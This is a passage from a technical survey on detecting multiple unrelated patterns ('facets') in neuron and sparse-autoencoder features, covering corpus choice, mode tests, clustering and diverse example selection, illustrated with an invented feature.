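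The study gives a reason to doubt that these three patterns are facets of one neuron. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, 82 percent of the sets from random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region and therefore supplies a different cluster, so the pattern of song questions may come more from the Quora data than from neuron 221.

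Some patterns did hold across corpora. The researchers tracked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9 percent in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce.

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. The top examples need to be collected separately for each dataset, because a pooled list would often leave some datasets out. For any one neuron and two datasets, the two ranges of top-ten activations overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other 62 percent, the top ten from the combined data would all come from one dataset.

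Even with more text, one pattern can still fill a feature's list of top examples, because a larger corpus contains more examples of the pattern that activates the feature most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues saw a neuron fire on many unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens of text. But in 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

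Later work on SAEs shows that the corpus also determines which features a researcher can study. Paulo and colleagues examined an SAE with 131,000 units for the language model Gemma 2 9B. In 10 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 256 tokens, 15 percent of the units never fired. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent never fired. The choice of corpus had little effect on the labels' average score, but that average doesn't show whether a given feature got the same label from both corpora.

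van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at features one at a time. They labelled and scored the same SAE features on four corpora, and separately on repeated random draws from one corpus. The average scores were fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. With three of their four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as chance would predict, or less.

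Van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement between the Pile and C4. A feature that scores well on web pages and badly on computer code may simply be specialised, but both of these corpora are collections of general web text, and they attribute the disagreement to noise in which examples the researcher happens to retrieve. Each corpus held only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. In a sample that small, the invented feature would fire on about 32 error-hiding passages, and a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about three times. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that small samples are unstable than that features change meaning between corpora. They ask researchers to report the name, size and subject matter of the corpus, how many examples they used and how they chose them, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure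 of stability.

The corpus can distort labels for image features as well. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE features both from their top five images and by steering, which meant adding the feature's direction to the model's internal state while it processed a blank image, then prompting it to describe the image. One feature was labelled "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images, but a dense cluster of thin branches by steering. Among the 300 features where the two methods' scores differed most, using top images with heatmaps turned a background label into an animal label in 125 cases. Hiding every part of the image where the feature wasn't active cut this to about 20. Showing only the parts where a feature is active is therefore an easy precaution, although it can't add images that the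 corpus lacks.

Researchers can also search the corpus deliberately for a rare facet. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seems to fire only on French, and they note that random samples and summary statistics will probably miss any very rare exceptions. They recommend reading its strongest examples in collections where little French should appear. For the invented feature, one could search workplace messages that contain no recipes or contracts. Error-hiding passages would then top the list, because the text that activates the feature more strongly would be absent. This works only if someone suspects what kind of text to search, and each pattern's share of the examples in such a collection can't be used to estimate its share in ordinary text.

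### Are weak activations facets or noise?

Most methods that look beyond the top examples include weaker firings, some of which may be noise. Paulo and colleagues found that labels were less accurate on the weakest firings, even when the labels were written from examples across the whole range of strengths. This would happen if some of those firings had no pattern to describe. Zhang and Wang define a feature as having one meaning if its sufficiently large activations share a property, which excludes small activations from the test.

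On the other hand, a label based on the strongest firings missed the Buffy passages, among others, and the dog-like animals that Oikarinen and Weng found at the lower activations of a snow-and-skiing neuron are a recognisable pattern. The best evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied three neurons that respond to the phrase "social security". Each neuron also fires on many other phrases, some of them more strongly, so a list of top examples could easily omit "social security". Yet the sum of the three activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else they examined. A weak response in one neuron can therefore carry precise information when later parts of the network combine it with other responses.

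A feature may also fail to fire on inputs that closely resemble its examples. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 activating examples of an SAE feature, asked for ten similar texts, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of those texts that made it fire. Of 1,347 features with clear labels, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 percent of a sample of the texts that failed as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83 percent for genuine ones, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million units against 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

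So a feature can fire on some inputs and not on others, even when people would call them all one kind of input. If the invented feature fired on only a fifth of error-hiding passages, its 1,000 firings would imply 5,000 such passages, and a monitor that relied on it would miss 4,000 of them. Tian and colleagues didn't measure whether weak facets are less reliable than strong ones. They also excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, so the results may not hold for rare features.

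Weak activations probably contain more noise than strong ones but also some real facets, which is a reason to test them before discarding them. For example, ignoring the invented feature's activations below 6 would keep 98 percent of the legal text but discard 84 percent of the error-hiding passages.

The control that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for top examples would work here too. A researcher could mix sets of weak firings with sets of random text from the same corpus and ask readers to look for patterns without telling them which sets are which. If readers find patterns in the weak firings no more often than in the random text, the weak firings are better explained as noise. If readers find a pattern in the weak firings and it appears again in a fresh sample, it belongs in the report as a facet.

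## Deciding how many unrelated patterns there are

Two people who sort the same few hundred firings by eye can easily get different numbers of groups. Statistical tests can check whether the distribution of activation values has more than one peak, and clustering methods can group the inputs by similarity. Both help, but neither gives an exact count of a feature's facets.

### Testing the activation values

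A test for several peaks starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the density has only one peak. It measures how badly the data fit that hypothesis, and rejects it if a fit that bad would be rare were the hypothesis true. Statisticians have three standard measures of how bad the fit is.

Hartigan's dip, from 1985, works with cumulative distributions. Let Fₙ(x) be the fraction of the n sampled values that are at or below x. The dip is the distance from Fₙ to the closest distribution F that has a single peak:

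D = min over F of max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|.

If the values form two separate groups, Fₙ has a flat stretch between two steep ones. No single-peaked distribution can follow that shape closely, so D is large.

Silverman's 1981 test estimates the density by placing a small bell curve of width h on every sampled value and adding the curves together. The number of peaks in this estimate never rises as h grows. The critical bandwidth for k peaks is the smallest h at which the estimate has at most k. If it takes an unusually large h to smooth the data down to one peak, the other peaks are unlikely to be accidents of sampling. To decide what is unusually large, the test draws new samples from the smoothed curve and computes their critical bandwidths for comparison.

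Excess mass, which Müller and Sawitzki proposed as a test in 1991, measures how much probability lies above a given height. Cut the density at height λ and choose k intervals that cover the parts above the cut as well as possible. The excess mass Eₖ(λ) is the probability inside those intervals minus λ times their total length. The test statistic is the most that one extra interval can add:

Δ = max over λ of [Eₖ₊₁(λ) − Eₖ(λ)].

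For k = 1, this is simply twice the dip.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the density has more than k peaks, or more than one for the dip test. It doesn't show how many more there are, or that they come from unrelated inputs. Even a single facet could produce several peaks. For example, a recipe feature might have two because it fires weakly on ingredient lists and strongly on cooking steps.

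The invented feature's smaller peak, which comes from the legal text, remains distinct with smoothing up to a bandwidth of about 0.65. But the peak is low and the valley before it is shallow, so Δ is only about 0.0036 and the dip about 0.0018. The dip test would need tens of thousands of firings to reject the hypothesis of a single peak, and with 1,000 it would almost certainly fail to reject it.

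This weakness is general. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2019) compared six tests on simulated data. In one case, 95 percent of the values came from a broad peak and 5 percent from a narrow one well away from it. With 200 values per sample and a 5 percent significance level, the dip test detected the second peak in none of 500 samples. Silverman's test detected it in 37 percent, and the paper's own test, which combines smoothing with excess mass, detected it in 28 percent. Hall and York's corrected version of Silverman's test detected it in every sample, but it requires the researcher to know in advance which interval contains the peaks.

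The dip did so badly because it can't exceed half the smaller group's share. Here that limit is 0.025, which is too small to be significant with 200 values. A facet with 1 percent of the firings can produce a dip of at most 0.005, even if its activations are completely separate from the rest. A nonsignificant dip is therefore poor evidence that a feature has only one facet.

Testing many features can produce many false positives. If 131,000 SAE units all had a single peak, a well-calibrated test at a 5 percent significance level would wrongly classify about 6,500 of them as having more than one. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.

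Counting the peaks on a smoothed curve can't replace a test, because the count depends on the amount of smoothing. In a well-known dataset on the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, one researcher saw two groups in a histogram, later researchers found seven with Silverman's test, and Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found four with their own test. In *critband*, Ruiyu Zhang and Qihao Wang (2026) generated 500 values from two well-separated bell curves, with 20 percent of the probability in one and 80 percent in the other. A standard program with automatic smoothing counted 772 peaks. They attribute this to too little smoothing, but the smoothed curve is a sum of 500 equally wide bell curves and can't have more than 500 peaks, so numerical errors must have added some.

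None of these tests can find the error-hiding facet, however large the sample, because it forms no peak of its own.

Fitting a mixture of bell curves can sometimes detect groups that form no separate peak. The researcher fits one curve, then two, then three, and picks a number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves. In eight of Ruiyu Zhang and Qihao Wang's simulated cases, some with heavy overlap, BIC gave the true number every time. For the invented feature, though, it would give two even with all 100,000 firings, because one slightly wider curve fits the recipes and error-hiding passages together almost perfectly. The activation values don't contain enough information to separate these two facets, so the researcher has to compare the inputs.

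### Why the data support "at least" but not "exactly"

Even a perfect test for extra peaks could establish only a minimum number, not an exact one. Chacón illustrates this with two densities that are close to each other, one with three peaks and the other with eight. The second is an estimate from 10,000 values drawn from the first, with too little smoothing, and its extra peaks are small ripples. One can always add ripples too small for the data to reveal, but flattening a large peak changes the density noticeably.

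Donoho (1988) turned this idea into a method in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*. The researcher draws a band around the sample's cumulative distribution, wide enough to contain the true one with 95 percent probability, and then finds the distribution inside the band with the fewest peaks. If that distribution has three peaks, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence that the true one has at least three. No similar method can set an upper limit on the number of peaks.

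The method is reliable but conservative. With 100,000 firings, the standard band extends about 0.0043 above and below the sample's cumulative distribution. A single-peaked distribution comes within about 0.0018 of the invented feature's distribution, so it fits inside the band, and we can conclude only that there is at least one peak. Concluding that there are at least two would take more than half a million firings.

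Some methods estimate an exact number, but they are often wrong. Arias-Castro and Jiang (2022), in *Fitting a Multi-modal Density by Dynamic Programming*, generated random mixtures of up to five groups and drew 10,000 values from each. They then picked the smallest number of peaks that fitted each sample closely. This number was right for 76 of 100 mixtures of bell curves and 66 of 100 mixtures of a more sharply peaked shape.

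Several clear examples from different documents can establish that a facet exists, but no sample can rule out others. A report can still limit how common the others might be. If three facets account for all of 299 fresh random firings, the rule of three allows this claim: "The feature responds to at least three patterns. With 95 percent confidence, anything else makes up at most 1 percent of its firings on this corpus." The report should not say that the feature has exactly three facets.

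### Choosing what makes two inputs similar

Clustering groups similar inputs, so the result depends on what counts as similar. The usual approach is to convert each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings. These numbers commonly come from one of three sources.

An external encoder is a separate model trained to give similar texts or images similar embeddings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses one to group text excerpts that strongly activate a feature. External encoders are convenient and tend to match human ideas of similarity, but they compare whole inputs, including parts that the feature ignores. If one of the invented feature's error-hiding passages is about a cook who hides a ruined sauce from the head chef, an external encoder might well group it with the recipes.

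The network's own activations can also serve as an embedding. A researcher records the activations of all the units in the feature's layer for each input, then clusters the inputs by those activations. The activations show how the network represents each input, but they still include everything else the layer detects.

The third option is to record only what made the feature fire. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, do this with the units in the layer below. For each input, they give lower unit i the score

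Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the lower unit's activation, a is the feature's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which a changes when aᵢ changes slightly. A lower unit gets a high score only if it is active and also raises the feature's activation. Two inputs are then similar if the same lower units made the feature fire on both.

Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the second-to-last layer of several ResNet image classifiers, and divided each set into two clusters. One neuron's images separated into lipsticks and boars. Another neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. Clustering its images by whole-layer activations could mislead, because the distance between two images also depended on whether they contained aeroplanes or boats. Clustering by the lower-unit scores was less affected.

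To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and measured distances with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. PURE's clusters were more clearly separated than clusters based on whole-layer activations, and almost as clearly separated as those from DINOv2, an external image encoder applied to the cropped images. This also held with three, four and five clusters. They acknowledge that they assumed CLIP distances reflect human judgement and did not test this with people.

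PURE would not find the invented feature's error-hiding facet if it used only the top 100 firings, which are all legal text. Applied to a large random sample, it might group the cook with the other error-hiding passages if the same lower units drive the feature in all of them. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) give a reason not to rely on mechanism alone. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, they study a language model's possible continuations of a text rather than single features, and find that continuations with similar meanings can have different mechanisms, and vice versa. A researcher could therefore cluster the firings once by meaning and once by mechanism, then read those the two methods place differently.

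*NeuronScope* (2026), by Liu, Miao and colleagues, clusters descriptions instead of inputs. A language model reads the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. A second step breaks the explanation into single conditions, and a third clusters the conditions by meaning. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 clusters in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

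These numbers are hard to interpret as counts of facets because they depend on how many conditions the language model writes down and how finely the clustering divides them. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, which suggests much less mixing, but this estimate is for a larger model and counts each side of a neuron separately. Liu and colleagues group the conditions rather than the inputs, so their clusters also don't show what share of the firings each pattern accounts for.

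### How k-means can hide a rare facet

Once the inputs have embeddings, the most common way to group them is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and places k centres. The method assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre. With k = 1, the best centre is the mean of all the points, so k-means extends averaging to several centres.

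For a whole distribution rather than a sample, the best k centres are called principal points. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points for Univariate Distributions*, give a simple formula for two principal points of a symmetric, single-peaked distribution such as the bell curve. If its centre is 0 and its density is f, they lie at −φ and φ, where

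φ = 2 ∫₀^∞ x f(x) dx.

For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, φ is about 0.80σ. Using two centres instead of one reduces the average squared distance from σ² to about 0.36σ², or by 64 percent, even though there is only one group. Splitting a group therefore always reduces the total squared distance that k-means minimises, and the reduction is greatest when the group is large and spread out.

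We can see the effect on the invented feature by placing its firings on a plane, with recipes centred at (0, 0), legal text at (10, 0) and error-hiding passages at (0, 10). Every facet has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, except that the recipes' horizontal standard deviation is σ. With three clusters, the two main options for k-means are to give each facet its own cluster, or to split the recipes in two and leave the error-hiding passages with them.

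Splitting the recipes reduces the average squared distance by

0.9 × 0.637σ² ≈ 0.57σ².

Leaving the error-hiding passages with the recipes increases it. When two groups with shares p and q share a centre, the increase is pq / (p + q) times the squared distance between them. Here that is

(0.9 × 0.01 / 0.91) × 10² ≈ 0.99,

or about 0.98 after a small correction for how the error-hiding passages divide between the two halves. The two options are equally good when σ is about 1.3.

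| Recipes' horizontal spread σ | Saving from splitting the recipes | Cost of leaving error-hiding with them | The three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.98 | Recipes, legal text, error-hiding |
| 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | Recipes, legal text, error-hiding, but only just |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.98 | Two halves of the recipes, legal text |
| 2.0 | 2.29 | 0.99 | Two halves of the recipes, legal text |

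K-means can miss the error-hiding facet even though it lies ten standard deviations from the recipes and has hardly any other firings near it. Rerunning k-means from different starting points doesn't fix this, because the split gives the smallest average squared distance. In general, a rare facet with share p, at distance d from a common facet with share P, gets its own cluster only if pd² exceeds roughly 0.64Pσ².

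Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and recipes can vary in cuisine, length and style, which gives k-means many more ways to split them. One remedy is to ask for more clusters than expected and merge those that show the same pattern. At σ = 2, for example, a fourth cluster would contain the error-hiding passages.

Another remedy is modal clustering, which Chacón describes. From each point, the method moves in the direction where the density rises fastest until it reaches a peak, then groups the points that reach the same peak. The error-hiding passages have their own peak on the map however widely the recipes spread horizontally, so they would form their own cluster. But the method needs a good estimate of the density. A sample of 299 firings would contain about three error-hiding passages, too few to show reliably whether they form a peak, especially in hundreds of dimensions.

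### Choosing the number of clusters

The simplest approach is to fix the number in advance. Dreyer and colleagues used two clusters in their main experiments, and PRISM uses five. A fixed number can work well for finding patterns, but it doesn't show how many there are, because every feature gets the same number. Dreyer and colleagues divided a neuron for coral structure into two clusters, although it appears to respond to only one thing.

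Another approach is to try several numbers and keep the best. A common criterion is the silhouette, which compares each point's average distance a to the other points in its cluster with its average distance b to the points in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters. The researcher picks the number of clusters with the highest average value. The method needs at least two clusters, because b is undefined when there is only one.

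The silhouette score can't reveal a pattern that k-means fails to separate. If the recipes' spread is 1.5, the three-cluster solution scores badly because it splits the recipes down the middle, and many of them lie close to the split. The two-cluster solution, which puts the error-hiding passages in the recipe cluster, scores much better. The researcher would conclude that there are two patterns and miss the third.

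In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also choose the number of clusters automatically for each neuron in an image model. They argue that a preset number limits how well a method works across different models. Their method avoids rules tied to one kind of network, which let them compare polysemanticity in transformers and in convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models. An automatic choice lets the number of clusters differ between neurons, but that number can still reflect accidental groupings unless the researcher checks it against data with no real groups.

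Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, attempt such a check. For each unit in two layers of a ResNet-50, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most strongly, embed them with CLIP and run k-means with two, three, four and five clusters. They keep the number with the highest average silhouette and compute three scores:

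- **Separation (S):** the average silhouette.
- **Label match (Q):** how closely the clusters correspond to the dataset's class labels.
- **Distinctness (D):** how much better each cluster's average embedding matches its best text description than its second-best, averaged over the clusters.

The Polysemanticity Index is the product of three numbers, one for each score. Each number comes from comparing a score with the scores from 20 randomised versions of the data. The number is between 0 and 1, and chance would produce 0.5.

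Real units had a higher index than randomised ones in 98.7 percent of pairs in the later layer and 94.0 percent in the earlier one. Most high-scoring units in the later layer had two or three clusters. One of them divided almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage.

However, a unit can beat randomised data without being polysemantic. A unit that responds to several dog breeds is only multifaceted, but it could have well-separated clusters that match different class labels and descriptions. The randomisation for S is also flawed, because Gupta and Kumar rotate all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The rotated data therefore have the same clusters as the original, so they can't show what the silhouette would be without clusters. A better comparison would use data with the same overall spread but a single peak, or the top patches for random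 directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used as a control.

The index is also sensitive to the set-up. Rankings of the units based on their top 40 and top 50 patches had a rank correlation of only about 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the text encoder was changed, the new distinctness scores for 200 units had a correlation of about 0.21 with the original scores.

One study tested whether the clusters affect a unit's behaviour by editing images for ten high-scoring units. Each edit replaced the patch that activated the unit most strongly. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's typical range. Patches from the unit's other cluster or from an unrelated unit lowered it. Inserting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original location.

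Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters are features the units really detect, but the result for the other cluster is puzzling, because if a unit responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with strongly activating foliage should keep the activation high. The patch may have clashed with the rest of the image, or the second cluster's patches may have activated the unit partly because of their surroundings. Placing patches from both clusters on the same plain background would help distinguish these explanations.

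### Two patterns or one pattern split in two

Suppose a method returns two clusters. They may be halves of one continuous group, varied appearances of one concept, or unrelated patterns.

If clustering has split one group in two, there is no gap between the halves, whereas few inputs fall midway between separate groups. When k-means cuts a bell-shaped cloud in two, the density midway between the centres is about 1.4 times the density at either centre. A researcher can check for a gap by projecting the inputs onto the line through the two centres and using the dip test to see whether their positions have more than one peak. This needs a fresh sample, because the centres were chosen to make the original groups look separate. If one cluster is rare, the dip test will again be too weak, and reading the inputs nearest the middle works better. There would be many similar recipes between two halves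 of the recipe group, but almost nothing between recipes and error-hiding passages.

A gap shows that the clusters are distinct, but not that they are unrelated. Red and green peppers could form separate clusters, with few intermediate colours between them. To test for a relation, the researcher can propose a concept that covers both clusters and try it on inputs that belong to neither. If the concept is "bell peppers", the feature should also fire on yellow ones. For recipes and legal boilerplate, the researcher might propose "text that tells people what to do". That explanation is wrong if the feature doesn't fire on exam instructions and safety notices.

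Distance in an external encoder is a rougher guide. Dreyer and colleagues subtract the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them, and take a large gap as a sign of different meanings. Their examples range from the lipsticks and boars to an obvious shared visual pattern, white spots, on dark round objects and on bird wings. The gap has no natural cut-off, but a researcher could set one by measuring how far apart the top examples of two randomly chosen features usually are. Clusters that are just as far apart are probably unrelated in meaning.

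Comparing the lower units that drive the feature on each cluster also helps. If the same units drive it on both, the inputs may share a cue that isn't obvious to a human reader. The clusters may still show a single concept even if the units differ. The dog-head unit in *Zoom In*, for example, combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads.

These tests can disagree, particularly when the clusters share a cue but not a meaning. A report can then list both clusters and state which tests found a connection. Readers who think the clusters show one concept can combine them, but they can't recover a pattern merged into another label.

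## Choosing real examples that cover every pattern

A short report has room for perhaps ten of a feature's firings, and the ten strongest may be nearly identical. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a related task, explaining a model's output by showing the training examples that influenced it most. The paper scores the selection as a whole, arguing that a very influential example teaches readers little if it largely repeats another.

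The selection rules below also take the whole set into account. They differ mainly in whether they count how many firings an example represents. This determines how they treat a rare facet or an outlier (a firing that resembles no other, such as one on a garbled web page).

### Maximal marginal relevance

Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, proposed this rule for search engines. They imagine a reporter who searches for airline disasters and has to get through more than 30 articles about the same crash before finding a different one. Their rule builds the list one item at a time. The next item is the candidate i with the highest value of

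λ · rᵢ − (1 − λ) · max over j in S of sᵢⱼ,

where rᵢ is the candidate's relevance, S is the set of items already chosen, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between i and j, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the rule ranks by relevance alone. In a test on news articles, one article was a duplicate of another. It ranked 9th of 20 at λ = 1 and 19th at λ = 0.7.

For a feature, the obvious measure of an example's relevance is its activation. In this example, relevance r is the activation divided by 12, and similarity is 0.9 within a facet and 0 between facets. The invented feature fires most strongly on a legal text, at about 11.8, so that text is picked first. The second-strongest legal text has an activation of about 11.5, the strongest recipe about 8.4 and the strongest error-hiding passage about 8.2. With an outlier at an activation of 1 also included, the picks are as follows.

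| λ | Picks, in order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Legal, recipe, error-hiding, outlier, then only legal |
| 0.7 | Legal, recipe, error-hiding, then only legal |
| 0.85 | Only legal |

At λ = 0.7, the rule selects an example of the rare facet and excludes the outlier, though an outlier with an activation above about 7 would be selected. Once every facet has an example, all the remaining candidates carry the same penalty, so the ranking depends only on activation and the other seven places go to legal text.

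If the weight on activation (λ) is high, the examples are no longer varied and match those from max-selection. Here, the change happens between λ = 0.78 and λ = 0.82, and above that range the first 20 picks are the 20 strongest firings. These limits depend on how the researcher scales activation and similarity, so a report that gives λ should also give the scaling.

The alternative is to use activation only as a threshold and treat every firing above it as a candidate, regardless of strength. This removes the bias towards legal text, but the threshold has to be low, because no selection rule can recover a facet whose firings all fall below it.

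Goldstein and Carbonell also ran a pilot study in which five undergraduates did search tasks with both the ordinary ranking and their more varied one, at λ = 0.5. Given a choice for a final task, four of the five chose the varied ranking. One described using it to find a topic and then switching to the ordinary ranking for closely related items. The study was too small to show whether variety made searches faster or more complete.

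### Farthest-first selection and facility location

The next two rules need only distances between inputs. We can compare the rules on the map used for k-means, with recipes at (0, 0), legal text at (10, 0) and error-hiding passages at (0, 10). We assume every facet has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions.

Farthest-first selection starts with any firing, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. It is a quick way to attack the k-centre problem, which is to choose a set S of k examples that minimises

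max over i of min over j in S of d(i, j),

the largest distance from any firing to its nearest example. Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, proved that the result is never more than twice the smallest possible value.

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It minimises the total distance instead of the largest:

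Σᵢ min over j in S of d(i, j).

Finding the best set is usually too slow, so researchers add one example at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the total distance most. Minimising this total is equivalent to maximising a score that gives each firing C − d points, where d is the distance to its nearest example and C is larger than any distance on the map. This score is submodular, which means that an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. The one-at-a-time method therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible score, by a 1978 theorem of Nemhauser and colleagues that Jitkrittum (2017) states in the slides *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*.

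If each rule picks three texts, starting with a recipe at the centre of its cloud, farthest-first takes its second text from the far edge of one of the two smaller clouds and its third from the far edge of the other. Its three picks cover all three facets, even though the error-hiding facet accounts for only 1 percent of the firings.

For facility location, what matters is how much each candidate would reduce the average distance, which is about 2.1 after the first recipe.

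| Next example | Reduction in average distance |
|---|---|
| A legal text | 0.79 |
| A second recipe | 0.14 |
| An error-hiding passage | 0.09 |

The second place goes to legal text and the third to another recipe. That recipe brings 90,000 firings only slightly closer to an example on average, but these small gains add up to more than the large gain for 1,000 error-hiding passages. The next three places also go to recipes, and the error-hiding facet gets the seventh. The theorem doesn't help, because even the best possible set of three leaves out the error-hiding facet.

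Next, add one outlier at (20, 20), far from everything else.

| | Farthest-first | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Without the outlier | Recipe, legal, error-hiding | Recipe, legal, recipe |
| With the outlier | Recipe, outlier, and legal (90% of the time) or error-hiding (10%) | Recipe, legal, recipe |

A single garbled page has taken the place of a facet with at least 1,000 firings. Legal text usually gets the last place because its cloud is as far from the recipes as the error-hiding cloud but has nine times as many points, so it is more likely to contain the farthest one. Solving the k-centre problem exactly would still choose the garbled page, since any set without it leaves that page about 18 or more from the nearest example. Facility location does not choose it, because doing so would reduce the average distance by only 0.0003.

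One outlier among ten examples does little harm. But 100,000 real firings probably include dozens of oddities, and farthest-first could fill most of the report with them. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (2023) adds randomness to the selection. The researcher estimates the number of outliers, then at each step picks one point at random from a slightly larger number of the farthest points. Picking from the 200 farthest firings would cover all three facets of the invented feature about 99 percent of the time, even with the outlier present. However, a facet with fewer firings than the assumed number of outliers may be treated as noise.

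A simpler precaution is to count the other firings near each pick. A typical error-hiding pick has more than 900 within a distance of 5, while the outlier has none. A lone firing could still be the corpus's only example of a pattern that is common elsewhere, so the researcher may want to run a targeted search before discarding it.

Farthest-first also tends to choose the least typical member of each facet. The legal text it chooses would usually be nearly four standard deviations from the centre of the legal cloud. After using the rule to find a facet, a researcher can replace the chosen text with a more central example.

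### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets in which similar items are unlikely to appear together. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal point processes for machine learning*, trace it to quantum physics and describe its use in choosing varied search results and summary sentences. The probability of choosing a set Y is proportional to the determinant of a matrix L_Y with the entries

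Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ · sᵢⱼ · qⱼ,

where qᵢ is the quality of item i and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j. For two items, the determinant is

qᵢ² · qⱼ² · (1 − sᵢⱼ²),

which is zero if they are identical. As *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) points out, this separates quality from similarity, so a researcher can adjust one without changing the other. For a feature, q could depend on activation. If it rises steeply enough with activation, the process selects only the strongest firings, as maximal marginal relevance does at a high λ.

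The process can be used in two ways, which treat rare facets very differently. The first is to choose the set with the largest determinant. Suppose that every firing has a quality of 1 and that similarity is 0.9 within a facet and 0 between facets. A set with one example from each facet has a determinant of 1, while two recipes and a legal text have only 0.19. The best set of three therefore covers every facet, however rare. But an outlier unlike everything else counts as much as a facet, so it can take one of the three places.

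The second is to draw a set at random from the distribution. A random draw of three covers all three facets only 6 percent of the time, which is better than the 0.5 percent for an ordinary random sample but still unreliable. Each set with two recipes and a legal text is less probable than each set with all three facets, but there are 45 times as many of them. Raising the similarity within facets to 0.99 increases the coverage rate from 6 to 47 percent. Random draws almost never include the outlier, because it appears in so few of the possible sets.

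Researchers usually search for the largest determinant by adding one item at a time. *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control* (2026) proves that the determinant's logarithm is submodular, but the logarithm is only sure to grow as items are added if L meets a further condition. The 63 percent guarantee holds only with both properties. The condition fails when every quality equals 1, because adding an item can then never increase the determinant. In that case, the researcher has to fix the number of examples in advance.

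*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) instead lets the number of selected items depend on how similar the items are. Like the number of clusters, this number is not a count of facets, because multiplying every q by the same constant changes where the selection stops.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, divide the places between two kinds of example. Prototypes are typical items that together represent the data, and criticisms are items that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, takes its name from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far two collections of points differ. It chooses n prototypes z from N data points x to minimise

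(1/N²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/Nn) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where k measures similarity and each sum covers all pairs. The first term is fixed, the second rewards prototypes for being close to the data, and the third penalises them for being close to one another.

The discrepancy is smallest when each facet makes up the same share of the prototypes as of the data. If k is 1 within a facet and 0 between facets, ten prototypes for the invented feature would be nine recipes and one legal text. They would show roughly how common the two largest facets are, but omit the third, error-hiding passages.

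The criticisms can fill that gap. For any input x, the method computes the witness function

f(x) = (average of k between x and the data) − (average of k between x and the prototypes).

When f is positive, inputs like x are more common in the data than among the prototypes. For the ten prototypes above, f is 0 for recipes, 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 for legal text and 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 for error-hiding passages. For an outlier, f is only 0.00001.

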